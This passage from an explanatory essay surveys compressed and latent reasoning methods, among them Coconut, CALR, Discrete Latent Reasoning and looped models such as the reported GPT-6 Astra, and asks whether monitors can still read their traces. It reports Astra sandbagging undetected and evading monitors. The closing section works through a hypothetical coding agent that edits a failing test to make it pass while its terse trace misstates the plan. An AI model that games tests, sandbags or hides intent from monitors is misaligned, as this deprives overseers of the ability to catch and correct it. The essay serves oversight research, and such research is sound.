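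Ramji and colleagues still think publishing the method does more good than harm. They argue that it makes an existing trade-off explicit, so developers can use symbols where cost matters and English where people need to read the reasoning. They add that English traces aren't reliably faithful and so offer only "surface-level legibility". If researchers made English traces more faithful, giving them up would become a harder choice, which they would welcome. They hadn't known of the debate about neuralese until readers pointed out the resemblance.

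The argument about faithfulness is only partly convincing. An English trace can leave out a great deal and still be useful to a monitor, like the pen shop trace, which contains the line "Manager expects 100, go with that". A person would have nothing comparable to read in a trace made of the 64 symbols. A developer could train a classifier to recognise symbol sequences that tend to precede misbehaviour, but the training would require known examples of that misbehaviour, and nobody could check the classifier's alarms by reading the trace.

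The proposed division of labour also requires developers to know in advance which tasks need oversight. The symbols are intended for cost-sensitive systems, such as an agent that handles routine orders, but even that agent may encounter a planted instruction.

### Codes with a way back to text

Other researchers keep some connection between learned codes and words. *Token Assorted*, by Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), replaces only the first steps of a written solution with codes. The codes come from a VQ-VAE, a network that learns to compress data into entries from a fixed codebook and to rebuild the data from them. The model trains on random mixtures of codes and text, which helps it adapt to the new tokens.

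For the pen shop, one or two codes might replace the addition, followed by "30 × 3 = 90" in ordinary text. A reader could check the multiplication but not where the 30 came from. The method shortened traces by 17% on average. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points on GSM8K for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 13.3 points on a set of Chinese exam problems for an 8-billion-parameter one. The reduction in length is small for a method that hides the start of the argument. Terse prompts shorten traces more and keep the whole trace in text.

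In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the entire trace with codes that they claim remain interpretable. Their system, Discrete Latent Reasoning, first turns each written solution into an image. Part of DeepSeek-OCR2, a system that reads text from images, compresses the image into a short series of vectors. Each vector is then replaced with the nearest of 10,000 codes, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the written solution from the codes.

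A language model then learns to write these codes itself. During reinforcement learning, it gets one reward for a correct answer and another if its codes decode into useful text. For the second reward, a separate model tries to solve the problem using the question and the decoded text. Because this model has the question, it may find the answer even if the text contains errors.

The first four rows of the results are for Qwen3-4B and the last is for Qwen3-VL-8B, which also reads images:

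| Benchmark | No reasoning | English reasoning (tokens) | Codes (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4% | 83.1% (120) | 62.2% (6.5) |
| GSM-Hard | 9.2% | 52.3% (189) | 19.3% (7.0) |
| SVAMP | 69.4% | 82.9% (54) | 72.3% (3.8) |
| MultiArith | 86.3% | 98.5% (58) | 97.8% (4.3) |
| MATH-500 | 33.5% | 69.4% (311) | 54.0% (30) |

The codes do better than the other latent methods in the paper but worse than English reasoning. On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, they provide less than a quarter of the accuracy gain that English reasoning does. On the easy MultiArith problems, they score less than a point below English reasoning, but the model already solves most of those problems without any reasoning.

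### What the decoded text proves

The claim that the codes are interpretable rests on the decoder and a few examples of its output. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly distance. The decoder outputs 3 × 60 = 180 "miles in a sprint" and then 180 × 3 = 540 miles. The arithmetic is right, but the unit should be metres, and 180 is the total for three sprints. In an example about Eliza's wages, the decoder calls her Ethan and mentions "extra comic pays". It also multiplies five hours by 12 dollars without explaining that 12 is her overtime rate.

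Chang and colleagues call such errors inconsequential because they leave the arithmetic intact. The correct numbers are evidence that the codes carry information specific to the problem, since the decoder receives only the codes and not the question. But a monitor often needs the details that changed. In a trace about sending money, replacing Eliza with Ethan could make a proper payment look like theft or hide a real theft.

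The decoder is likely to make some errors because the codes hold so little information. One of 10,000 codes carries at most 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits. An English solution to a GSM8K problem takes about 120 tokens, so the codes supply at most about 0.7 bits per token, compared with about 1.2 in the QwQ traces examined earlier. The decoder therefore probably has to fill in part of the solution with whatever is most plausible. It also learned from mathematical solutions, so it might well turn an unusual motive into ordinary arithmetic.

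A good reconstruction wouldn't show that the model uses the codes to represent what the decoder translates them into. The two networks train separately from the same codes, and the decoder's errors don't affect the model during supervised training. The reward for decodable text brings the two networks closer together, but it depends on whether the text leads to the right answer, not on whether it describes the model's computation. Researchers could test whether the meanings match by replacing the code that decodes as "60" with one that decodes as "70" and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

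### What the readability requirement costs

Most of these systems have results on MATH-500, which allows a rough comparison. Tokens are in brackets:

| Method | Model | Ordinary reasoning | Short form | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch-of-Thought | Qwen3-8B | 87.2% (878) | 81.3% (294) | 3.0 |
| CLSR, router sets the rounds | Qwen3-8B | 87.2% (878) | 86.8% (257) | 3.4 |
| CLSR, one round | Qwen3-8B | 87.8% (905) | 86.2% (134) | 6.8 |
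| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Qwen3-8B | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) | 11.6 |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.4% (311) | 54.0% (30) | 10.5 |

CLSR with one round and Abstract Chain-of-Thought produce reasoning of almost the same length. CLSR used 134 tokens and lost 1.6 points, while Abstract Chain-of-Thought, whose symbols are unreadable, used 144 and lost 1.8. Abstract Chain-of-Thought has a much higher compression ratio mostly because the English traces it was compared with were longer.

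Abstract Chain-of-Thought has the higher absolute accuracy, but its model was trained on 600,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning, while CLSR did not change the model's weights. The test conditions also differ. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% in one paper and 87.2% in the other, a larger gap than the accuracy either method lost.

Other comparisons are even weaker. The two papers score HotpotQA differently, use different sets of GPQA questions, and use AIME problems from different years. ORION's thirteenfold saving is an average over six benchmarks with a much smaller model. Supertokens save only about 8%, but unlike the methods in the table, they can be converted back to the exact English.

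On GSM8K, zxsimon's Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with 57 tokens of ordinary text. Discrete Latent Reasoning used about a ninth as many tokens on a model half the size and scored 62.2%. Codes can be much shorter than any notation a person could read, but so far the shortest have lost the most accuracy.

These results don't show that making traces readable hurts performance much at around 140 tokens per problem. Researchers could measure the effect directly by repeating the training for Abstract Chain-of-Thought with a codebook of digits, operators and a few hundred common words, while keeping the model, data, reinforcement learning and 128-token limit the same. They would also have to test whether people could follow the resulting traces.

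## Reasoning in vectors: Coconut and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Readers can't understand the codes in Abstract Chain-of-Thought and Discrete Latent Reasoning on sight, but the model still has to choose them one at a time from a fixed list. Latent reasoning, which readable notation is meant to make less attractive, doesn't use a fixed list.

The best-known example is Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

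### How Coconut works

A model's forward pass ends with a vector called the last hidden state, which the model normally uses to choose the next token. Coconut instead feeds this vector back in as the next input. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text for the answer.

Nobody knows beforehand which vectors would help, so the model has no examples to copy. Hao and colleagues instead start from written solutions and remove one step at a time, beginning with the first. In their arithmetic tests, two vectors replace each step. Applied to the pen shop, the training would go like this:

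| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20+10=30; 30*3=90; answer 90 |
| 1 | two vectors; 30*3=90; answer 90 |
| 2 | four vectors; answer 90 |

Training scores the model only on the text that remains. At stage 1, the two vectors don't have to encode "20+10=30", as long as they help the model write "30*3=90". They may therefore not translate back into the words they replaced.

Hao and colleagues ran every test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. ProsQA is their own set of logic puzzles, in which the model has to find a path through a web of invented categories. The numbers in brackets count everything the model generates, including the answer:

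| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| No reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut trained without the gradual stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Gradual stages, but no vectors | 21.6% (2.3) | 95.5% (8.2) |

On GSM8K, the 8.2 consists of six vectors and about two tokens for the answer. With those six vectors, Coconut achieved two thirds of the accuracy gain that written reasoning gave. On ProsQA, most of Coconut's gain came from the training schedule, since a model that went through the same stages without any vectors scored almost as well (last row).

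### Progress since 2024

CODI, a later method that trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors, has closed the gap in arithmetic on GPT-2. In tests by Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*), it scored 41.8% on GSM8K, compared with 41.9% for written reasoning.

Larger models have been harder. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, compared several methods on a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, using GSM8K and GSM-Hard, its variant with larger numbers:

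| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 81.2% | 53.4% |
| No reasoning | 26.2% | 9.5% |
| Coconut | 16.1% | 5.2% |
| CODI | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| CALR, their own method | 63.8% | 16.8% |

Coconut and CODI did worse than no reasoning. These figures come from a competitor, so they may understate what the older methods can do with careful tuning. CALR, which uses 32 vectors where the written solutions average 127 tokens, does much better on GSM8K, but on GSM-Hard it provides only about a sixth of the gain from written reasoning.

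*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) suggests that this weakness in arithmetic arises because vectors, unlike written text, don't round off errors. Suppose the model's internal state is slightly off after it adds 20 and 10. As long as "30" is still the most probable token, the model writes exactly 30 and the next step starts without the error, whereas a vector would carry the error forward.

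In their analysis, each step adds a little noise and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After M steps, the expected squared error is (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) times what a single step adds. If each step increases the existing error by 10%, that multiple is 27 after ten steps and 211 after twenty. If each step shrinks it by 10%, the multiple is 4.6 after ten steps and never exceeds 5.3. So vectors can work for long calculations, but only if training keeps L below 1.

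Written text protects only against errors too small to change the token. If the model writes 31 instead of 30, the mistake carries into every later step. A dense notation gives the same protection as English, because "30" is as exact in shorthand as in a full sentence.

### Why vectors are hard to train

A model can learn from every position in a written passage at once because the text already exists. To practise predicting word 501, for example, it needs only words 1 to 500.

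The model must compute each fed-back vector before it can compute the next, and all of them change whenever training adjusts the weights. Hao and colleagues had to run n + 1 passes to train on n vectors, so an example with six vectors took seven passes. Learning from a single trace of 20,000 vectors would take 20,001 passes, one after another.

Training must also trace each error back through the whole chain of vectors, and the resulting corrections tend to become unstable over long chains. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, tracing errors back through only the last few steps can partly remedy this. That saves time but gives the model less guidance on its earlier steps.

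The post also explains why the obstacle may matter less in future. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate its trace step by step anyway, whether in words or vectors. Until recently, AI companies used about a hundred times more computing power for learning from existing text than for later training. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two had become equal. The obstacle shrinks as later training takes a larger share of computing power, but it doesn't disappear, because a model can still process a finished written trace in parallel when learning from it.

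Developers can also train a model on text first and then convert it to reason in vectors, as Hao and colleagues did. But this still required written solutions and the gradual stages. Without the stages, Coconut scored slightly below a model with no reasoning. Zou and colleagues argue that direct training must fail because the vectors a model produces at first are nothing like valid reasoning.

### What the vectors contain

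Hao and colleagues thought Coconut's vectors could hold several possible next steps at once. To check, they made the model switch to text partway through a puzzle and recorded the probability of each continuation. In one example, a category called "lempus" was the most likely continuation after the first vector, with a probability of 0.33. After the second, "rorpus", on a different branch, had a probability of 0.87. They interpreted this as a search along several paths in parallel. Such a search would be an advantage of vectors, because a written token commits the model to one path.

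Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that couldn't have been searching in this way. It went through Coconut's stages but received fixed tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. They then removed the vectors, or the fixed tokens, from trained models and measured accuracy again:

| Model | ProsQA, before → after removal | GSM8K, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
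| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut with the stages mixed together | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

Coconut didn't need its vectors on the puzzles, where the search pattern appeared, but it clearly needed them for arithmetic. The model in the last row improved without them, perhaps because mixing the stages had trained it more on writing out its steps.

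Aswal and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the vectors as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Changing the vectors and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test than decoding them.

Wei and colleagues ran this test on an earlier system called Render-of-Thought, which trains its vectors to match images of written solutions. Replacing the vectors with ones from a different problem only lowered accuracy from 43% to 42%, but deleting them lowered it to 1%. So the model needed vectors of the right kind, but they worked as a signal to answer and carried almost no information about the question.

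In the same experiment, the version of Discrete Latent Reasoning without reinforcement learning hardly used its codes, even though they decode into roughly correct arithmetic and contained much of a solution. Accuracy stayed near 53% when the codes came from another problem, and was still 51% with no codes at all. The model worked out its answer from the question alone, so a monitor would have been reading text that hardly affected the answer.

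CALR's training addresses both failures. A separate reader has to produce the answer from the vectors without seeing the question, and a decoder has to reconstruct the written solution from the same vectors. With this training, swapping in vectors from another problem cut accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%. The decoded text contained 74% of the intermediate values for the problem being solved, compared with 7% of those for other problems.

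This outside supervision also made the model more accurate. Removing it from the last stage of training lowered the GSM8K score from 63.8% to 56.3%. The supervision covers both the answer and the written solution, so it's unclear which helped, but the requirement to stay decodable evidently didn't prevent the gain. The decoded text available to a monitor would still lack about a quarter of the intermediate values and, as with Discrete Latent Reasoning, might leave out a motive.

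### What The Information reported about Astra

Until September 2026, all this concerned small research models. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. According to Hashim, the report's source was an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development.

Recurrent depth means running some of a model's layers several times before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that repeats its middle two layers. With three rounds, the data goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model has the depth of an eight-layer one. It then has to write a token. Coconut instead passes the vector to the next position, and the model can continue for as many steps as its developer allows without writing a token.

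Sheffield and colleagues' measure of hidden serial work reflects this difference, since it multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of loops or vectors. For a model with 100 layers, it works out roughly as follows:

| Design | Layers between one readable token and the next |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 |
| All layers run twice per token | 200 |
| 1,000 vectors in a row, as in Coconut | 100,000 |

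The first reactions paid little attention to this distinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with expletives. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems begin to reason in vectors and then escape human monitoring. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that some experts saw a dangerous step towards models with opaque reasoning.

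OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to keep confused reporting from starting a race toward unmonitorable AI. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to an ordinary model than to Coconut. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the written trace. A looped model may need fewer written steps because it does more computation before each token, but a larger model may too. A model that runs 32 layers twice is not obviously harder to monitor than one with 64 separate layers.

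### Why the factor of two left doubts

Sheffield and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's depth through looping would equal years of depth growth in ordinary models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post whose author also wrote *13 Arguments*, cites earlier tests on open-weight models. In those tests, about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. However, the author isn't very confident in the figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

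Greenblatt's main concern after the reply was that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and be able to raise it later with little or no retraining. An ordinary model can't be deepened this way, because extra layers require more compute throughout training. Greenblatt also asked whether the design makes it natural to scale up depth in future models, and whether Astra's hidden reasoning had improved faster than the trend.

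Researchers have already built models with an adjustable amount of latent reasoning. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model that can repeat a block of layers any number of times. They trained it with an average of 32 loops, and it can run with 64. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) uses three models with about a billion parameters each to show that developers can also add loops to an existing model.

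But larger looped models have used fewer loops. The post on Astra includes a literature survey that its author had Claude Fable write and mostly hadn't checked. According to that survey, the model of Geiping and colleagues has 3.5 billion parameters, while the largest looped model so far has 20 billion and uses only two loops. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because every loop takes computing power that the model could have used to write more tokens, and a repeated layer adds no new knowledge. With a fixed amount of computing power, the best number of loops may therefore be small.

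Depth per token may also be the wrong quantity to limit. In an ordinary transformer, a late layer's result can return to an early layer only through a written token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes how a looped model can break this rule. To save memory, the model of Geiping and colleagues can let several loops share one slot for the values it stores at each token. With ten loops and five slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 builds on the result of loop 6.

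Each token could then extend a hidden calculation by about five loops, so after 100 tokens the calculation would be about 500 loops deep, even if the tokens were filler. No public evidence shows that Astra shares storage this way. A commenter argues that if it did, OpenAI's statements about depth would border on outright lies. However, Pachocki didn't specify in his reply whether he was counting depth for each token or over a whole trace.

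The post also reports tests of several OpenAI models on long chains of small sums, with written reasoning switched off. Astra managed chains about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best, could manage, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. Astra could sometimes guess the result without doing all the steps, so the author designed harder versions, in which Astra's lead was about threefold.

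This informal test suggests that Astra does unusually well without a trace, but it can't show why. If the uncertain rule about layers holds, doubling the depth would produce close to a sevenfold gain over GPT-4, so a gain of that size doesn't require a hidden channel between tokens. Better training could also explain some of it. Sheffield and colleagues also call the cause of Astra's reduced monitorability unclear, but note that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth.

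### The case for a wider shift

The first argument for reasoning in vectors is that a model discards information when it reduces a vector to a single token. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of the text a model writes serves only to keep the language coherent. *13 Arguments* claims that, in the limit, a model that can reason in vectors is strictly more powerful, because it can still write text whenever text works better.

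That last argument is correct but has little bearing on the near future, because it leaves out the effort of learning to use the vectors. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning in words, and there is no similar collection of useful vectors. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code, so they have to translate the results of any reasoning done in concepts far from human language. Vectors have less advantage over words when the concepts are close to human language.

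Developers also benefit commercially from readable traces, which help them see why a model ignored an instruction or whether someone is misusing it. A commenter on *13 Arguments* adds that a readable trace could help improve the model. The developer could have the model find the mistake in its own trace and insert a correction, then train it on the result if the answer improves.

Past failures count against vectors too, but less than they did in 2025, when the post could still say that no such model worked at scale. If the report about Astra is accurate, a frontier developer considered some form of recurrence worth using. That isn't evidence that long chains of vectors work, because looping avoids the main obstacle to training them. The number of loops per token can be small and fixed, and the model can process all the tokens of a text in parallel within each loop.

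The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the gain. If vectors made models only slightly better, developers would probably stay with text because of the training costs and the loss of readable traces. *13 Arguments* expresses doubt that companies would keep using text for long if the gain were large.

### Whether a dense notation would change the incentive

On easy problems, short text currently gives better results than vectors, even though a notation can't match a vector's capacity. AlexWortega's terse model lost only one point on GSM8K while using a third of the tokens. CALR, on a model of the same size, lost 17 points when it replaced 127 tokens with 32 vectors. The comparison is rough because the two models had different baseline scores and training, but it gives developers who want cheaper traces little reason to give up text for now.

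A dense notation also keeps the practical advantages of English over vectors, since models can train on it in parallel and it rounds off small errors at each step. But under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, the invented symbols of Abstract Chain-of-Thought don't count as readable steps, so a notation built on such symbols would add to the model's hidden serial work.

The notation would be much less useful if vectors could solve problems that text can't. AlexWortega's model also lost most of its accuracy on AIME, so terse text is weakest on the hard problems where a more capable method would help most. A vector system that stayed accurate on such problems would attract developers, however little compute a written trace took.

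A dense notation would not discourage looping either, because a looped model still writes a trace and can write it in any style. Using one might even make developers more likely to use the other. Suppose a model writes a trace of 20,000 English tokens and runs 100 layers per token, or 2 million layers in all. At a compression ratio of 3, the trace would have about 6,700 tokens, and the developer could use the saved computation to run 300 layers per token. The total computation would be unchanged and a person could still read every line, but the model would do three times as much computation between tokens. A developer that adopted a dense notation to keep its models monitorable would therefore also have to limit their depth, which Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose.

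## Whether a monitor can still catch misbehaviour in a terse trace

Researchers have mostly tested monitors on traces in ordinary English, so the evidence about terse traces is largely indirect. In a March 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks by making unfinished work look complete. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, a monitor that saw only the model's code caught about 60% of the most common kinds of cheating, while one that also read the trace caught 95%. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for bad thoughts in its trace, it stopped writing them down but kept cheating.

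The incriminating part of a trace was often as short as "let's hack", so a monitor doesn't always need a long trace, provided the incriminating words are still there.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published a standard set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues. The tests are of three kinds:

| Kind of test | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to find |
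|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change to the prompt, such as a hint, that shifts the model's answer | Signs that the change influenced the answer |
| Process | A problem with only a few known routes to the answer | The route the model took |
| Outcome | A task whose result shows whether the model misbehaved | Signs of the misbehaviour |

A terse trace could pass one kind of test and fail another. The equations "20+10=30; 30*3=90" show how the model solved the pen shop problem, so they would pass a process test. An equally short trace that ended in 100 would fail an intervention test if it left out the manager's note. Only the outcome tests deal with misbehaviour itself.

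The main score, G-mean², is the monitor's sensitivity (the share of bad runs it flags) multiplied by its specificity (the share of good runs it doesn't flag). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score and defines it this way.

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in 200. The monitor flags 90 of the cheating runs and 20 of the honest ones. Its sensitivity is 90/100 = 0.9, its specificity is 180/200 = 0.9, and its score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0 and therefore scores 0. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

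At maximum reasoning effort, scores ranged from about 0.65 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.82 for OpenAI's o3-mini. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, the monitor would be right about 81% of the time for Claude and 91% for o3-mini.

Even a good score can leave reviewers with a lot to read. If the monitor in the example checks 10,000 runs, 10 of which involve cheating, it catches 9 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. People or other models then have to review the flagged traces, which is harder when the notation is slow to read.

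The findings mentioned earlier, that longer traces are generally easier to monitor and that the monitorability tax is small, both come from models that reason in English. They don't show what a developer would gain or lose by using a dense notation.

Guan and colleagues also followed two models, o3 and GPT-5.1, through training and found no material decline in monitorability overall. But on some tasks that the models could complete with less reasoning, such as science questions with planted hints, the traces got shorter and monitorability fell. This is the closest the study comes to testing terse traces, but a model that needs less reasoning probably leaves steps out, whereas a notation is supposed to keep the steps and write them more briefly.

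### Schoen's objection

Bronson Schoen, who worked on the paper that published o3's traces, disagreed with the reassuring conclusion while reviewing *Monitoring Monitorability*. In a comment on Andresen's essay, Schoen argues that the tests use narrow and "highly incriminating" tasks. If a model is about to skip a unit test, almost any accurate account of its plan reveals the misbehaviour. Schoen accepts that monitors may keep catching such cases but is more worried about sabotaged research and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

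Misbehaviour is harder to catch when each step can look like an ordinary decision. For example, an agent that wants an experiment to fail might choose a sample too small to show anything. In English, it might write "I'll use 50 cases, which won't be enough to find the effect". In a dense notation, it might write only "n=50", which an honest agent in a hurry could also write. Tests in which the action itself is incriminating wouldn't measure the effect of leaving out the reason.

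*When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* supports the complaint that the tests are too easy. It reports that current models have saturated existing monitoring benchmarks, so having a model read the trace is often enough for simple detection tasks. A dense notation could therefore score well on such a benchmark and still be much harder to monitor for subtler misbehaviour.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

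On 3 September 2026, nine months after *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI published its *Safety overview* with GPT-6 Astra. The overview states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its trace and better able to control what the trace contains. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors, it could sandbag undetected. On sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

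The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes further results from OpenAI's system card for Astra. The model successfully controlled the contents of 60.9% of traces that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly, which is one of the cases Schoen was worried about.

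Some of the decline occurs because Astra reasons in fewer tokens, which leaves less evidence. When it knew about a monitor and was misbehaving, it sometimes shortened its trace further. In one test, Astra had step-by-step guidance on a forbidden side task. Up to about 10,000 tokens, it reliably evaded a monitor that read only its trace, but it did much worse beyond that.

But length is only part of the explanation. According to the system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Astra is significantly less monitorable "across most output token lengths". So a monitor can generally learn less from an Astra trace than from a Sol trace of the same length.

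This makes some of the good news about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for better alignment comes from reading the trace. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80 cases. If the monitor flags Astra 40 times, that could mean Astra misbehaved 50 times and was just as easy to catch, or that it misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught only half the cases.

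Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence, and rules out training pressure on the trace and changes to the architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole drop. The drop is larger than the earlier trend would suggest, and an OpenAI paper from March found that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its trace. The essay also suggests that recurrent depth may have contributed, though OpenAI considers its effect small.

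If Korbak is right, a better notation would help only with tasks for which the model still needs to write, because no notation can reveal reasoning that a model does without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematics without a written trace and put its time horizon at about 30 minutes, meaning roughly that it can solve problems that take a person that long. The expectation in *Astra is hard to monitor* had been 5 to 9 minutes. The institute warns that its result may be too high if the test problems were in Astra's training data.

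OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can reason using information in its trace that an ordinary reading doesn't reveal. When OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems as side tasks, a monitor with access to both the trace and the actions always detected them. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, though, which made them easier to detect. OpenAI infers that a model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

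*Astra is hard to monitor* points out a gap in that inference. Someone plotting a revolution can keep useful notes, such as a train timetable, in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as the notes never mention the revolution. A model can likewise use its trace for the innocent parts of a forbidden task.

A notation designed for bare facts could make this worse. A monitor might notice if a long English trace lists files and line numbers but never states the model's goal, whereas that omission would be normal in a notation where every trace is a list of facts. A developer could require each trace to state a goal, but a model that controls its trace well could state an acceptable goal instead of its real one.

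### Does length help through content or repetition?

Longer traces may be easier to monitor because they contain more of the reasoning. If so, a dense notation that keeps every step should be about as easy to monitor as English. But if longer traces help because they repeat the same thought in different words, shortening them would make monitoring harder.

Suppose a monitor overlooks one in five mentions of a bad plan. If an English trace mentions the plan three times and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the monitor misses all three 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. A notation that states the plan once raises the miss rate to 20%. In practice the mistakes would be related, because a monitor that misses a phrase once may miss it again, so repetition would help less than this.

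*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) provides a way to separate the two effects. Its central quantity, I(Z;O|X), measures how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the model's final action or answer O for a reader who already knows the prompt X. If an agent faces the same choice many times and cheats in half the runs, a reader who sees only the prompt has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. A trace that always states the plan removes that whole bit, regardless of the trace's length.

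Repetition doesn't increase this quantity, so an ideal monitor would do as well with the short trace as with the long one. Real monitors miss things, and the paper analyses the gap between them and an ideal monitor separately. If a notation loses no content, any extra mistakes must be part of that gap, and the developer can try to reduce them by training the monitor on the notation.

The framework fits sandbagging less well because it assumes that the property of interest depends only on the prompt and the action. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to, so a monitor must identify the reason for the answer as well as predict it.

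Guan and colleagues' finding about length can't show which effect matters more, because a model that reasons with more effort probably both takes more steps and repeats itself more. OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.4 have the same ambiguity, because they plot the score against trace length at different levels of effort. A direct test would be to rewrite traces from runs with known misbehaviour in a notation, keeping every step, and give the monitor the originals, the rewrites, and a third version that repeats each important step in the notation. No one seems to have published such a test.

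Astra's monitorability fell even at the same trace length, so content matters. We don't know whether keeping the content is enough to preserve monitorability, because nobody tested shorter traces with the same content. A shorter trace could also help a monitor, because less irrelevant text would surround the important line.

In practice, compression often removes content too. A developer could check for this with the method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which scores both legibility and coverage, meaning whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Bare equations with undefined letters might have good coverage but be hard to read, while a fluent summary that skips the decisive step would be easy to read but have poor coverage.

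### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a coding agent has to repair the pen shop's sales program. A test expects 90 dollars, but the program returns 60 because it leaves out the second sale. Instead of fixing the program, the agent decides to change the test. In English, its trace might be:

> The test expects 90 but the program returns 60. Finding the bug could take a while. I'll change the test to expect 60 so that it passes.

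A monitor can hardly miss that. In a dense notation, the same plan takes about 20 tokens instead of about 30:

```
exp 90, got 60
fix C: slow
-> edit T: exp 60
```

In the glossary, "exp" means the test's expected value and "got" means the value the program returned. C is the program's code, T is the test, and the arrow introduces the next action. A monitor with this glossary can recover the whole plan, including the agent's reason for avoiding the proper fix.

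Now suppose that during training the agent earned its reward whenever the test passed, whichever file it had changed. It often wrote "edit C" before changing either file, and C gradually came to mean "the file to change". Its trace now reads:

```
exp 90, got 60
-> edit C
```

According to the glossary, this is a plan to repair the program, but the agent opens the test and replaces 90 with 60. The agent need not have meant to deceive anyone, since the reward never depended on what C meant. If it changes the test in half of such runs, the three traces compare as follows:

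| Trace | What a monitor expects, using the glossary | Information about which file will change |
|---|---|---|
| English | The agent will change the test | 1 bit |
| Notation, original meanings | The agent will change the test | 1 bit |
| Notation, shifted meaning | The agent will repair the program | 0 bits |

The last trace carries no information because the agent writes the same thing before both kinds of edit, so even an ideal monitor couldn't tell the edits apart. If the agent had swapped C and T instead, the trace would still carry the full bit. A monitor relying on the glossary would get every case wrong, but it could learn the new meanings by comparing many traces with what the agent did next.

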